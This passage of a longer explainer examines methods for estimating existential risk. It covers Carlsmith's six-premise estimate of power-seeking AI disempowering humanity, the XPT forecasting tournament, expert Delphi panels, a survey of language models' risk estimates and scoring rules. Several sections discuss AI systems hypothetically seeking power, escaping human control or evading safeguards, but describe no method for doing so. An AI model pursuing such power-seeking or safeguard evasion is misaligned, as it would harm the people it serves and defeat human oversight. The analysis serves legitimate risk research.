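In October 2022, Hellman gave a much higher estimate in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*. He compared the risk before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing it once a year. With a six-chambered revolver, that is about 1% a year before the invasion and 17% a year during the war.

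A more cautious report from a committee of the US National Academies, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), discussed several conflicts that might lead to nuclear war but did not try to estimate the risk from them.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the risk of an AI catastrophe from six premises about what would happen by 2070. None of these steps had a record like that of laboratory infections, so Carlsmith used his own credence for each premise, conditional on the ones before it.

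The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand fairly accurately what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

| Premise | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | 65% |
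| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

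Carlsmith rounded this to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, without giving new credences for the individual premises.

Some premises are easier to check than others. Someone who became certain of the first and kept Carlsmith's other figures would raise the total to 7.9%, and becoming certain of the second as well would raise it to 9.9%. Evidence about these two premises can arrive long before any catastrophe. But even after a system has caused a trillion dollars of damage, people will still disagree about how likely all of humanity is to lose power, and by the time they find out, it may be too late to recover.

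Carlsmith warns readers not to rely heavily on his numbers. When he tried high and low values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

He also warns that the number of premises can affect the answer. People may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the product. If someone never goes above 90%, the highest possible result is 53% with six premises and 12% with twenty. Using fewer premises can instead make the estimate too high, because people may overlook that one broad premise requires several things to happen.

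As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is again about 5%, but he did not think this removed the possible bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. A better test would give different versions of the argument to people who had seen none of them.

His chain also leaves out some routes to the same catastrophe. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such routes. He excludes AI catastrophes that do not involve power-seeking systems.

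### How errors grow

When people multiply uncertain numbers, they also combine the uncertainties. Suppose that four factors are each uncertain by a factor of three, meaning that the true value has about a two-in-three chance of lying between a third of the estimate and three times the estimate. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying the numbers becomes adding them. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the sum grows with the square root of the number of factors. With four factors it doubles, so the uncertainty in the product is

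3^√4 = 3² = 9

The true answer then has about a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of nine of the estimate, and a 95% chance of being within a factor of about 75.

When some estimates are too high and others too low, the errors partly cancel. But if four estimates are each off by a factor of three in the same direction, their product is off by a factor of 3⁴, or 81. This can happen when one person is optimistic about every estimate, as Lipsitch and Inglesby accuse Fouchier of being. He describes his adjustments as conservative, but almost all of them lower his estimate of the risk.

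Decomposition can still be better than guessing the answer directly. If an analyst could only guess the final probability to within a factor of 100, estimating each of four steps to within a factor of three would be a large improvement. Decomposition helps most when each step has its own evidence, as could be the case for laboratory escapes. Splitting one guess into six smaller guesses adds no evidence, though it lets other people see where they disagree.

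### Steps that depend on one another

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage and multiplied these to get about a 2% chance of winning the nomination. Trump won it the following year.

An event with a 2% chance does sometimes happen, so Trump's victory alone does not prove that Silver's number was wrong. The problem was that passing one stage was evidence about the next. Suppose that Trump's support was equally likely to be solid, giving him a 90% chance at every stage, or shallow, giving him 10%. His chance at any one stage, considered by itself, would be 50%. But his chance of passing all six would be

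½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%

After Trump passed the first stage, an observer should have been 90% confident that his support was solid and should have raised their estimate of his chance of passing the second from 50% to 82%. After he passed the second, his chance of passing the third would be 89%.

Carlsmith mentions the same difficulty. His later premises have to be judged as if the earlier ones had already come true, and people may find it hard to imagine such a world fully. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage despite precautions, that would be evidence that the precautions were weak, and the chance of a larger disaster should be higher than it seems today.

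Dependence can also lower the risk. A serious accident might lead governments to restrict AI systems, making the next step less likely. Carlsmith expects such warnings and allows for them in his credences, although he doubts that people would always respond well enough. Dependence raised the probability in Silver's case, but a product of many steps is not always too low.

### The mean and the typical value

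In the 2022 essay *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates argued that multiplying single best guesses hides how much the answer could vary. He used a survey to collect estimates for each step in a model based on Carlsmith's premises. A computer then repeatedly drew one estimate for each step at random and multiplied them. Most products were small and a few were large. Bates concluded that the best estimate of the risk from out-of-control AI was about 1.6%.

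A simpler case shows why the choice of average matters. Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps, and the true chance of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the others.

| Steps with a 90% chance | How likely this case is | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 66% |
| 3 | 4 in 16 | 7.3% |
| 2 | 6 in 16 | 0.81% |
| 1 | 4 in 16 | 0.09% |
| 0 | 1 in 16 | 0.01% |

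The median risk is 0.81%, but the mean is 6.25%, almost eight times as high. About two thirds of the mean comes from the single worst case. One could therefore truthfully say either that the risk is probably below 1% or that the chance of a catastrophe is about 6%.

Bates summarised his results with the geometric mean of the odds, which is about 0.9% in this example, close to the typical value. The objection is that someone who does not know which case is true should use the ordinary mean. Across many such worlds, a catastrophe would occur in 6.25%, so someone who accepted bets at odds based on 0.9% would lose money.

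The geometric mean is easier to justify for combining estimates from different people, because it keeps one extreme answer from dominating the result. But Bates's method treats survey answers both as different people's opinions and as a set of equally plausible worlds, which are not the same thing. Anyone combining opinions also has to decide how much to trust each person, and an averaging formula can't determine that.

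Another objection is that Bates drew the estimates for each step separately. A person who is pessimistic about one step may also be pessimistic about the others, and the steps may share causes. If the four steps in the example were always all 10% or all 90%, with equal chance, the mean risk would rise from 6.25% to about 33%, though each step would still average 50%.

### Scenarios nobody listed

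A decomposition covers only the routes to catastrophe that somebody has thought of. For natural hazards, humanity's long survival is evidence that the overlooked routes are unlikely, but it offers no such evidence for new technologies.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide possible AI catastrophes into events that have already happened, events people have imagined but not seen, and events nobody has imagined. Ordinary risk analysis relies mainly on the first group. They propose writing scenarios regularly to move as many events as possible out of the unimagined group, then estimating the probability and cost of each.

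They take their model from American terrorism insurance. In a 2024 questionnaire, the government described an invented attack with radioactive material in Atlanta and asked insurers how much they would have to pay for damaged property, lost business and injured workers. No such attack had occurred, but the detailed description gave the insurers something definite to estimate.

For AI, one team would write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, including what might cause or prevent them. Insurance underwriters, working independently, would then estimate how often each might happen and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the teams would repeat the process. In the simplest model, the expected annual loss from an event is its frequency multiplied by its average cost. A disaster that happens once in 50 years on average and costs $100 billion would add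 $2 billion to the expected annual loss.

Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the underwriters separate from the writers partly because a vivid story can seem more probable than it is. They expect the process to reduce excessive fear as well as complacency, since underwriters can assign a low probability to an implausible story. They show in a mathematical model that, under certain assumptions, the process gives better estimates than relying on past events alone. The model does not show how accurate underwriters would be about catastrophes they have no claims data for. They also accept that their method cannot remove the deepest uncertainty.

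As a partial check, two teams could write scenarios separately. If each team listed 20 and ten appeared on both lists, the method ecologists use to count fish in a lake would give an estimate of 40 scenarios in all, including ten that neither team had found. But the method assumes every scenario is equally easy to imagine. If some are hard for everyone, the true number is higher.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a possible sequence in which an AI-related failure has serious effects, spreads widely, continues despite attempts to stop it, becomes a catastrophe for civilisation and leaves people unable to recover. They do not estimate a final probability. Each step needs its own evidence. An experiment that shows an AI system pursuing the wrong goal supports the beginning of the sequence but does not show that the failure would spread or that people could not stop it.

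They do not propose one chain for all AI risks. A system that escapes human control may have to evade its safeguards, whereas one that helps a malicious user may be working as intended. People could also lose power without any sudden disaster, by handing over more and more decisions. A single multiplication would hide these differences and might lead people to strengthen a safeguard that matters for only one route.

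Studying the steps can still show what would reduce the risk. If a safeguard halves the probability of one necessary step and leaves the later conditional probabilities unchanged, it halves the risk along that route, whether the risk was 1 in 10 or 1 in a million. Researchers may be able to measure the safeguard's effect on that step in experiments even if they cannot estimate the probabilities of the other steps. The effect on the total risk is harder to establish because it depends on how much of the risk comes from other routes. If the total risk comes equally from two mutually exclusive routes and the safeguard halves the risk along only one, the total falls by a quarter.

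## Asking experts and forecasters for a number

Carlsmith supplied every probability in his chain himself, and Ord did the same for his table of hazards. Researchers can rely less on one person's judgment by asking many people. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), and the psychologist Philip Tetlock wanted to do this on a large scale. Karger gave two reasons in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024): Ord's widely cited figures were one philosopher's opinions on subjects as different as nuclear war and AI, and earlier surveys had mostly covered one hazard at a time.

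### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, most of whom worked on a particular hazard such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics. The superforecasters had earned the title by accurately predicting things like foreign elections, protests and the price of gold over a year or two.

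FRI spent about six months writing definitions. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, it defined a catastrophe as an event that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The blog's author is unsure whether anything in recorded history would count even as a catastrophe. He says the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about a fifth of the world's people, but over several decades.

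Everyone estimated the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and also answered some of 45 shorter-run questions. They did this in four stages.

1. Each participant gave forecasts and reasons without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and they revised their forecasts after discussion.
3. FRI merged the two kinds of team, and the members debated and revised again.
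4. Each team read the forecasts of other teams and could revise a last time.

Because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, FRI rewarded accurate forecasts of nearer events, the explanations that teammates voted most useful, and accurate guesses about what other participants would say. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had proposed scoring this last kind of guess for questions with no early answer.

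The table gives the median estimates at the end of the tournament.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |

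The figures for single hazards in the experts' column come from specialists in that hazard.

The two groups agreed about natural extinction. Their estimate works out to about 1 in 2 million a year, well below the upper bound implied by humanity's long survival. They also gave similar forecasts of global warming, according to Astral Codex Ten. The experts gave higher numbers than the forecasters on questions where both had little or no record to work from.

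The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that people who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for nuclear and biological risks. Karger suggests that people with high and low estimates may disagree about how fragile the world is, in which case arguments about AI alone would not lead them to agree.

Dividing each group's median estimate for extinction from AI by its median for an AI catastrophe gives a rough chance that such a catastrophe would go on to cause extinction. That chance is about one in five for the superforecasters and one in four for the experts. These are similar, so most of the eightfold gap between the groups' extinction estimates comes from disagreement about whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity.

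Different expectations about technical progress explain only part of this disagreement. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. When FRI later asked superforecasters to suppose that people would build artificial general intelligence by 2070, their median for AI extinction rose only from 0.38% to 1%. The groups differed more about what advanced AI would do. The experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2–3%.

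Experts and forecasters even disagree about how the hazards rank. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction. Ord gives engineered pandemics more than 30 times the risk of nuclear war, though he is estimating existential catastrophe rather than extinction.

### Four months of argument

Before any discussion, the AI experts put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap in percentage points had roughly halved, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times, and this ratio is what matters when multiplying the probability by the damage.

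Karger gives little weight even to this movement. It is statistically significant only if one treats the forecasts as independent, but the participants had been reading one another's forecasts for months. News about AI safety during the tournament might also have reassured the experts. He saw very little convergence on most other questions.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this stalemate puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence as Bayes' rule prescribes. Under that rule, a person who regards an opponent as honest and well informed should treat the opponent's estimate as evidence and move towards it. They find the stalemate less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when events will not soon show whether they were right. They report in support that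 the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried the others were.

That pattern is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it. Someone who sincerely expects AI to stay manageable until 2030 and become dangerous later would also make ordinary short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones.

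Participants had more practical explanations. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted by Astral Codex Ten, thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype. Another participant wrote in a comment on FRI's announcement that they had spent about 90 minutes on one initial forecast and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten most of the details.

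The Forecasting Research Institute tried again under better conditions in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, with 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics at 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and Karger thinks they largely understood each other's arguments by the end, but their estimates barely converged. They also expected events before 2030 to narrow the gap only slightly, since the answer to the most informative short-term question would close it by only about one percentage point on average.

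The two sides were closer on other questions. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields. Over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI and the sceptics gave 30%. Karger concludes that much of the dispute is about timing. But the thousand-year question also counted outcomes short of extinction, such as the loss of half the population, so some of the agreement may come from the wider definition.

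The Unjournal, which publishes independent reviews of research, released two reviews of the XPT report in the summer of 2024, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. In a comment on FRI's announcement, The Unjournal says that the 2025 article did not meet the reviewers' larger requests, which included more statistical measures and inference. It used an AI model, Claude 4.5, to compare the versions, and invited corrections.

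Better statistics would help show how much participants changed their estimates. Another commenter points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the more worried experts were more likely to leave, the experts' median could fall without anyone changing their mind.

### Five per cent or 1 in 15 million

In FRI's public survey, 912 college graduates gave median estimates of 5% for extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures lie between the superforecasters' and the experts'. Karger's first thought was that FRI could have asked random people on the internet instead of specialists.

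The follow-up survey listed rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers as "1 in X". This lowered the median estimate to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

The two answers about extinction differ by a factor of 750,000. At least one of them must be wrong by a factor of more than 800, since even a best estimate midway between them on a logarithmic scale would be that far from both. The respondents had learned nothing new about AI, war or disease, so their answers depended far more on the form of the question than on what they knew about the danger.

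The lower figure may not be more accurate. When FRI removed the rarest events from its list, several respondents chose the lowest probability that remained. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list. People can be equally vague with percentages. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance that it causes extinction at about 15%.

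titotal attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number that a person has just seen, even an irrelevant one. In a well-known experiment, people who saw a high number come up on a roulette wheel gave higher estimates of how many African countries belong to the United Nations. "1 in X" brings lotteries to mind, and the lightning example strengthens the effect. But percentages may act as an anchor too, because the ones people meet in daily life mostly lie between 1 and 100.

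Because FRI changed the format and added the examples at the same time, the experiment cannot show which mattered more. A commenter on FRI's announcement suggested testing the two changes separately. One group would see rare events as percentages, such as a 0.0003% chance of dying by lightning, and the other would see common events as odds, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

When Karger spoke to Rodriguez and Harris in 2024, FRI had not tried the second version on superforecasters or experts, so the experiment doesn't show how the wording affects them. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters work with probabilities more easily.

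Another commenter replied that the effect could be far smaller for superforecasters and experts than for the public and still be huge. The commenter suggested that superforecasters' estimates might drop by a factor of 1,000 and experts' by a factor of 10,000. Those drops would lower the XPT's median chance of extinction to 1 in 100,000 for superforecasters and about 1 in 170,000 for experts, making experts the less worried group.

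Researchers can test different ways of asking for estimates by using rare events whose frequency is known. In the interview, Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the recorded 1 in 50,000. FRI has begun a larger experiment of this kind, led by Pavel Atanasov. It may show which way of asking produces better estimates for stings and lightning, but researchers will still have to assume that the same method works for extinction, which has no recorded frequency to check against.

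### Reasons to expect errors in both directions

Guesses at a small probability can differ enormously because they have no natural lower limit. In one survey that titotal describes, AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ran from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Some other guesses are easier to bound. Most people do not know the population of Tanzania, but they know that it is more than ten thousand and less than a billion, so titotal reckons that they can hardly be wrong by more than a factor of 100,000.

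People who know little about a danger often give a middling number to avoid sounding overconfident, but ignorance about an event is not in itself a reason to think it likely. titotal imagines Ed, who knows nothing about supervolcanoes. Ed feels that he cannot be 99% sure Yellowstone will not have a huge eruption in the next 50 years, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes Ed's answer about 700 times too high.

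Uncertainty can still justify a higher number, as the possible flaws in collider safety reports did, when someone has a serious argument that the risk may be large. Ed has no such argument, but to others his 5% looks the same as a 5% that someone reached by weighing a real possibility.

The people who give estimates are also self-selected. People who think a danger is large are more likely to spend their careers on it, so specialists would probably give higher estimates than outsiders even if studying the subject taught them nothing. About 42% of the XPT's experts, compared with 9% of its superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which existential risk is a central concern. In the summer of 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a probability of 30% on a question much like the XPT's catastrophe question, compared with the superforecasters'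 9%. Astral Codex Ten suspects that the site attracts people who already worry about existential risk.

Selection can also lower an estimate. Karger points out that the most alarmed experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours on a tournament. Three superforecasters told him they had declined because they thought the risks were negligible, and without them the superforecasters' median may be too high. He warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' estimates, because both could be too high or both too low.

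Some biases mainly lower estimates. People tend to expect the future to resemble the past, and may avoid frightening information. McCluskey thought that superforecasters had learned to discount new claims about AI after decades of exaggerated ones. Other biases raise estimates. A vivid film can make a disaster seem more likely, and researchers may prefer to believe that their own field is saving humanity. Nobody knows how large these biases are, so knowing their direction does not help much in correcting an estimate.

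When forecasters defer to one person's estimates, they repeat that person's errors, which makes the errors harder to notice. During the XPT, Karger saw an expert justify a forecast by citing Ord's book. A superforecaster replied that this was one random philosopher's opinion, and the exchange ended there. If ten experts had relied on Ord's table, their forecasts would have looked like ten pieces of evidence but added nothing to his judgment.

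But ignoring everyone else would also be a mistake, since other people may know more. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten reluctantly lowered his estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction from 33% to 20–25% after reading the XPT results. He suggests that people could act partly on others' views while separately recording what they would have concluded alone. Anyone combining opinions can then use the separate figures and avoid counting the same opinion twice.

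### When averaging helps

Suppose that 100 forecasters each tend to be wrong by a factor of ten, some too high and some too low, and that their errors are independent. Averaging their estimates on a logarithmic scale reduces the typical error to a factor of

10^(1/√100) ≈ 1.26

The average is much better than most of the individual estimates. But if all 100 estimates also share an error that makes them ten times too high, the average will be about ten times too high, and asking another thousand people with the same error will not correct it.

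Most groups fall between these extremes. Let ρ be the correlation between any two people's errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. A group of n equally accurate people is then worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, a group of 100 is worth about five independent forecasters. A group of a million is worth no more than that.

Individual errors partly cancelled on the XPT's short-run questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that taking the median improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual forecasts. Nobody can compare extinction forecasts with outcomes to measure how much of the error is shared. The survey of graduates suggests that shared error can be enormous. With 912 respondents, one person's mistake hardly affects the median, but changing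 the question moved it by a factor of 750,000.

A narrow interval around a median forecast can mislead. A commenter on FRI's announcement noticed that the upper end of the superforecasters' 95% interval for total extinction risk was only twice the lower end. Another commenter explained that this interval describes how precisely the tournament measured the median forecast of people like its participants. It does not include the forecasters' individual uncertainty or any error they shared.

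### What 241 language models agreed on

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, collected answers that agreed far more closely. He asked 241 language models from 33 developers for the probability that AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. He used the exact wording of a 2023 survey that 1,321 AI researchers answered, and asked each model five times at each of its reasoning settings.

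| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The researchers disagree so much that their average estimate is either 5% or 16%, depending on the type of average used. For the models, the choice of average makes almost no difference.

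The models' agreement is weak evidence about the risk, because the models were trained on much of the same text. That text probably includes the 2023 survey and many articles about it. Surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources were mentioned in 18% of the models' explanations. Developers also train models to give acceptable answers, which may favour moderate numbers. Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, and warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans.

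If models mostly repeat published estimates, they would give an answer of about 10% whether the true risk was 0.1% or 50%. That answer would be nearly as probable in one case as in the other, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1 and the answer would be weak evidence for either risk. The narrow spread measures only the errors that the models do not share, so it does not show that their answer is accurate. If the correlation between their errors were 0.9, all 241 together would provide only as much information as 1.1 independent forecasters.

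Simple repetition explains some of Kauk's findings less well. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. This could mean that more capable models estimate the risk more accurately, or that they have absorbed more writing by people who worry about AI. More reasoning time barely changed the estimates but widened their ranges, mostly by raising the upper end. Newer models' estimates were closer together than those of older models, but no higher.

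Kauk proposes training models without the published estimates to see whether they still give similar answers. If they did, the agreement could not be explained by models copying those numbers. The models would still share the arguments and assumptions in the rest of their training data, so the test would remove only one source of shared error.

### A panel in three rounds

The Delphi method is meant to keep the benefits of discussion while limiting deference. Experts answer anonymously and explain their answers, then read what the others wrote and may revise. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used three such rounds with 272 experts in late 2025. Anonymity makes it harder to defer to a famous colleague, and the written explanations can reveal that two people disagree only because they read a definition differently.

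The experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over a five-year horizon. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if organisations and governments kept to their existing practices. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons development, the average estimate was 21.5%.

These figures are not comparable with the XPT's. Saeri and colleagues counted more than a million deaths as catastrophic, or a financial loss of more than $100 billion even with no deaths. In the XPT, a catastrophe required about 800 million deaths. An expert could consistently give a 21.5% chance of the first kind of catastrophe by 2030 and agree with the superforecasters' 2% for the second kind by 2100. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind, and that small changes to the thresholds could move some risks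 above or below 10%.

Readers also cannot add up the 24 risks, because the risks overlap heavily. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the 18 larger risks were independent, the chance that at least one caused catastrophic harm would be at least 85%, but with the overlap it could be much lower.

The average of 21.5% has a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. This interval shows how precisely the average was estimated, not how closely the experts agreed after three rounds. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 30 points, the interval would extend about 6 points on either side of the average with 100 experts and about 3 points with 400, even though both panels would be equally divided.

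Researchers have to compare the spread of individual answers in the first and last rounds of discussion to tell whether disagreement narrowed. Even if it did, experts might have changed their answers because they found a mistake or because they wanted to be closer to the majority. Their written reasons can help distinguish the two, since others can check a new argument, while citing only the panel's average adds little.

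## Whether forecasting records can show whose estimate is better

Tournaments and surveys have produced many different estimates of extinction risk, and nobody can check them against outcomes. People can instead check how well the same forecasters predicted other events, and give more weight to those who did well. This works only if a score can distinguish a good estimate of a small risk from a bad one, and if skill at short-term questions carries over to events like extinction.

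### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. This number is negative, so the table shows it without the minus sign, as a penalty. Lower scores are better under both rules.

| Forecast of rain | Brier, rain | Brier, no rain | Logarithmic, rain | Logarithmic, no rain |
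|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that people get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 80% and reports 80% can expect a Brier score of 0.16. Reporting 60% or 100% would worsen it to 0.20.

A forecaster's score means little on its own because it depends on how hard the questions were. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, points out that a perfect record would be unimpressive if every question were about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Forecasters can only be judged relative to one another, and the comparison is fairest when they answer the same questions.

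Forecasters who disagree about the probability of a rare event get nearly the same score if it doesn't happen. Someone who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.0001, and someone who gave it a one-in-a-million chance gets practically zero. That difference is too small to notice among scores on ordinary questions about elections and prices.

### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use this weakness to argue that no track record can reveal who exaggerates tail risks, which are very unlikely outcomes with very large consequences. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them exactly. F always reports the true probability.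 G does too, but never goes below 1%, so G gives a 1 in a million event a 1% chance.

Suppose forecaster F is better than another forecaster, but the two differ on only one question in a hundred. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that each would have to answer about a hundred million questions under the logarithmic scoring rule, or a trillion under the Brier rule, before F had a 95% chance of getting the better average score. They conclude that a systematic overestimate of tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

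Their footnote gives only a rough derivation, which leaves out the constants. With the constants included, the number of questions is

N = 2.7 × V / d²

Here d is F's average advantage per question, V is the variance of the difference between F's and G's scores on one question, and 2.7 is the square of 1.645, the number of standard deviations that corresponds to a 95% chance. If G's minimum forecast is ε, d is about ε²/4 under the logarithmic rule and ε³/3 under the Brier rule.

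| | Logarithmic | Brier |
|---|---|---|
| F's average advantage per question | 0.000025 | 0.00000033 |
| Variance of one forecaster's score | 0.25 | 0.039 |
| Questions needed, if F and G answer different ones | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Questions needed, if they answer the same ones | 110,000 | 80,000 |

If F and G answer separate sets of questions, the footnote's figures are somewhat too low. But the figures are so large mainly because of luck on questions where F and G are equally good. One of them may happen to get more surprising elections, which affects their scores far more than G's habit does. If both answer the same questions, their scores are identical on 99% of them, so this luck cancels out and about 100,000 questions are enough under either rule.

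Among 100,000 questions, about 1,000 concern events with a true probability below 1%. G gives each of these 1%, so G expects ten of them to happen. Their true probabilities average 0.5%, so about five will. That difference is roughly what it takes to notice the error. If a tournament asked only about events this rare, 1,000 questions would be enough.

An even smaller number is enough when the true probabilities are far below 1%. Suppose that G gives 1% to each of 300 independent events, and none of them happens. If G were right, the probability of this would be

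0.99^300 ≈ 5%

If each event had a chance of 1 in a million, the probability of this result would be 99.97%. The result favours the lower figure by about 20 to one, which exceeds the ten-to-one standard used earlier for humanity's survival. An overestimated tail risk can therefore be detected in principle, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor conclude.

There is no set of comparable events for existential risk. AI experts gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Humanity would have to survive about 100 independent risks of that size for its survival to be strong evidence that the estimate is too high, and there is only one this century. Asking more questions about the same danger would not help much. If a forecaster gives each of 300 cities a 1% chance of destruction in a nuclear war, the survival of all 300 is hardly more informative than the survival of one, because a single war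 could destroy many of them.

A forecaster's record on unrelated rare events, such as bank failures and deaths from lightning, could show that they habitually say 1% when the true probability is 1 in a million. That would be a reason to distrust their other small probabilities, but it would not show whether their estimate for AI came from the same habit or from an argument about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who predicts that aliens will land within a year. The record would convince nobody, because predicting elections is too different from predicting an alien landing.

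They also suspect that the logarithmic rule encourages exaggeration. Anyone who gives a probability of zero to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so they argue that an unsure forecaster should choose the higher end of the plausible range. But the rule also penalizes overestimates. Suppose 1,000 independent events each have a true probability of 0.1%, and one happens, as expected.

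| Forecast for every event | Total logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (correct) | 7.9 |
| 1% | 14.6 |
| 0.01% | 9.3 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 |

Under the scoring rule, an estimate ten times too high gets a worse average score than one a thousand times too low. A cautious forecaster might still prefer many small penalties to one large one, but that choice does not improve the average score.

They make a stronger point in another footnote. A forecaster who is 90% confident that a risk is 0.1%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 20%, does best by reporting the mean, about 2.1%. Readers may then assume the forecaster thinks the risk is probably about 2.1%, when the forecaster thinks it is probably 0.1%. As with multiplied steps, most of the mean comes from an unlikely possibility, in this case the 20% risk.

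### The first 38 answers from the XPT

The XPT included short-run questions partly so that its organisers could compare participants' accuracy with their views on extinction. In a 2025 report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. These 38 questions concerned AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons.

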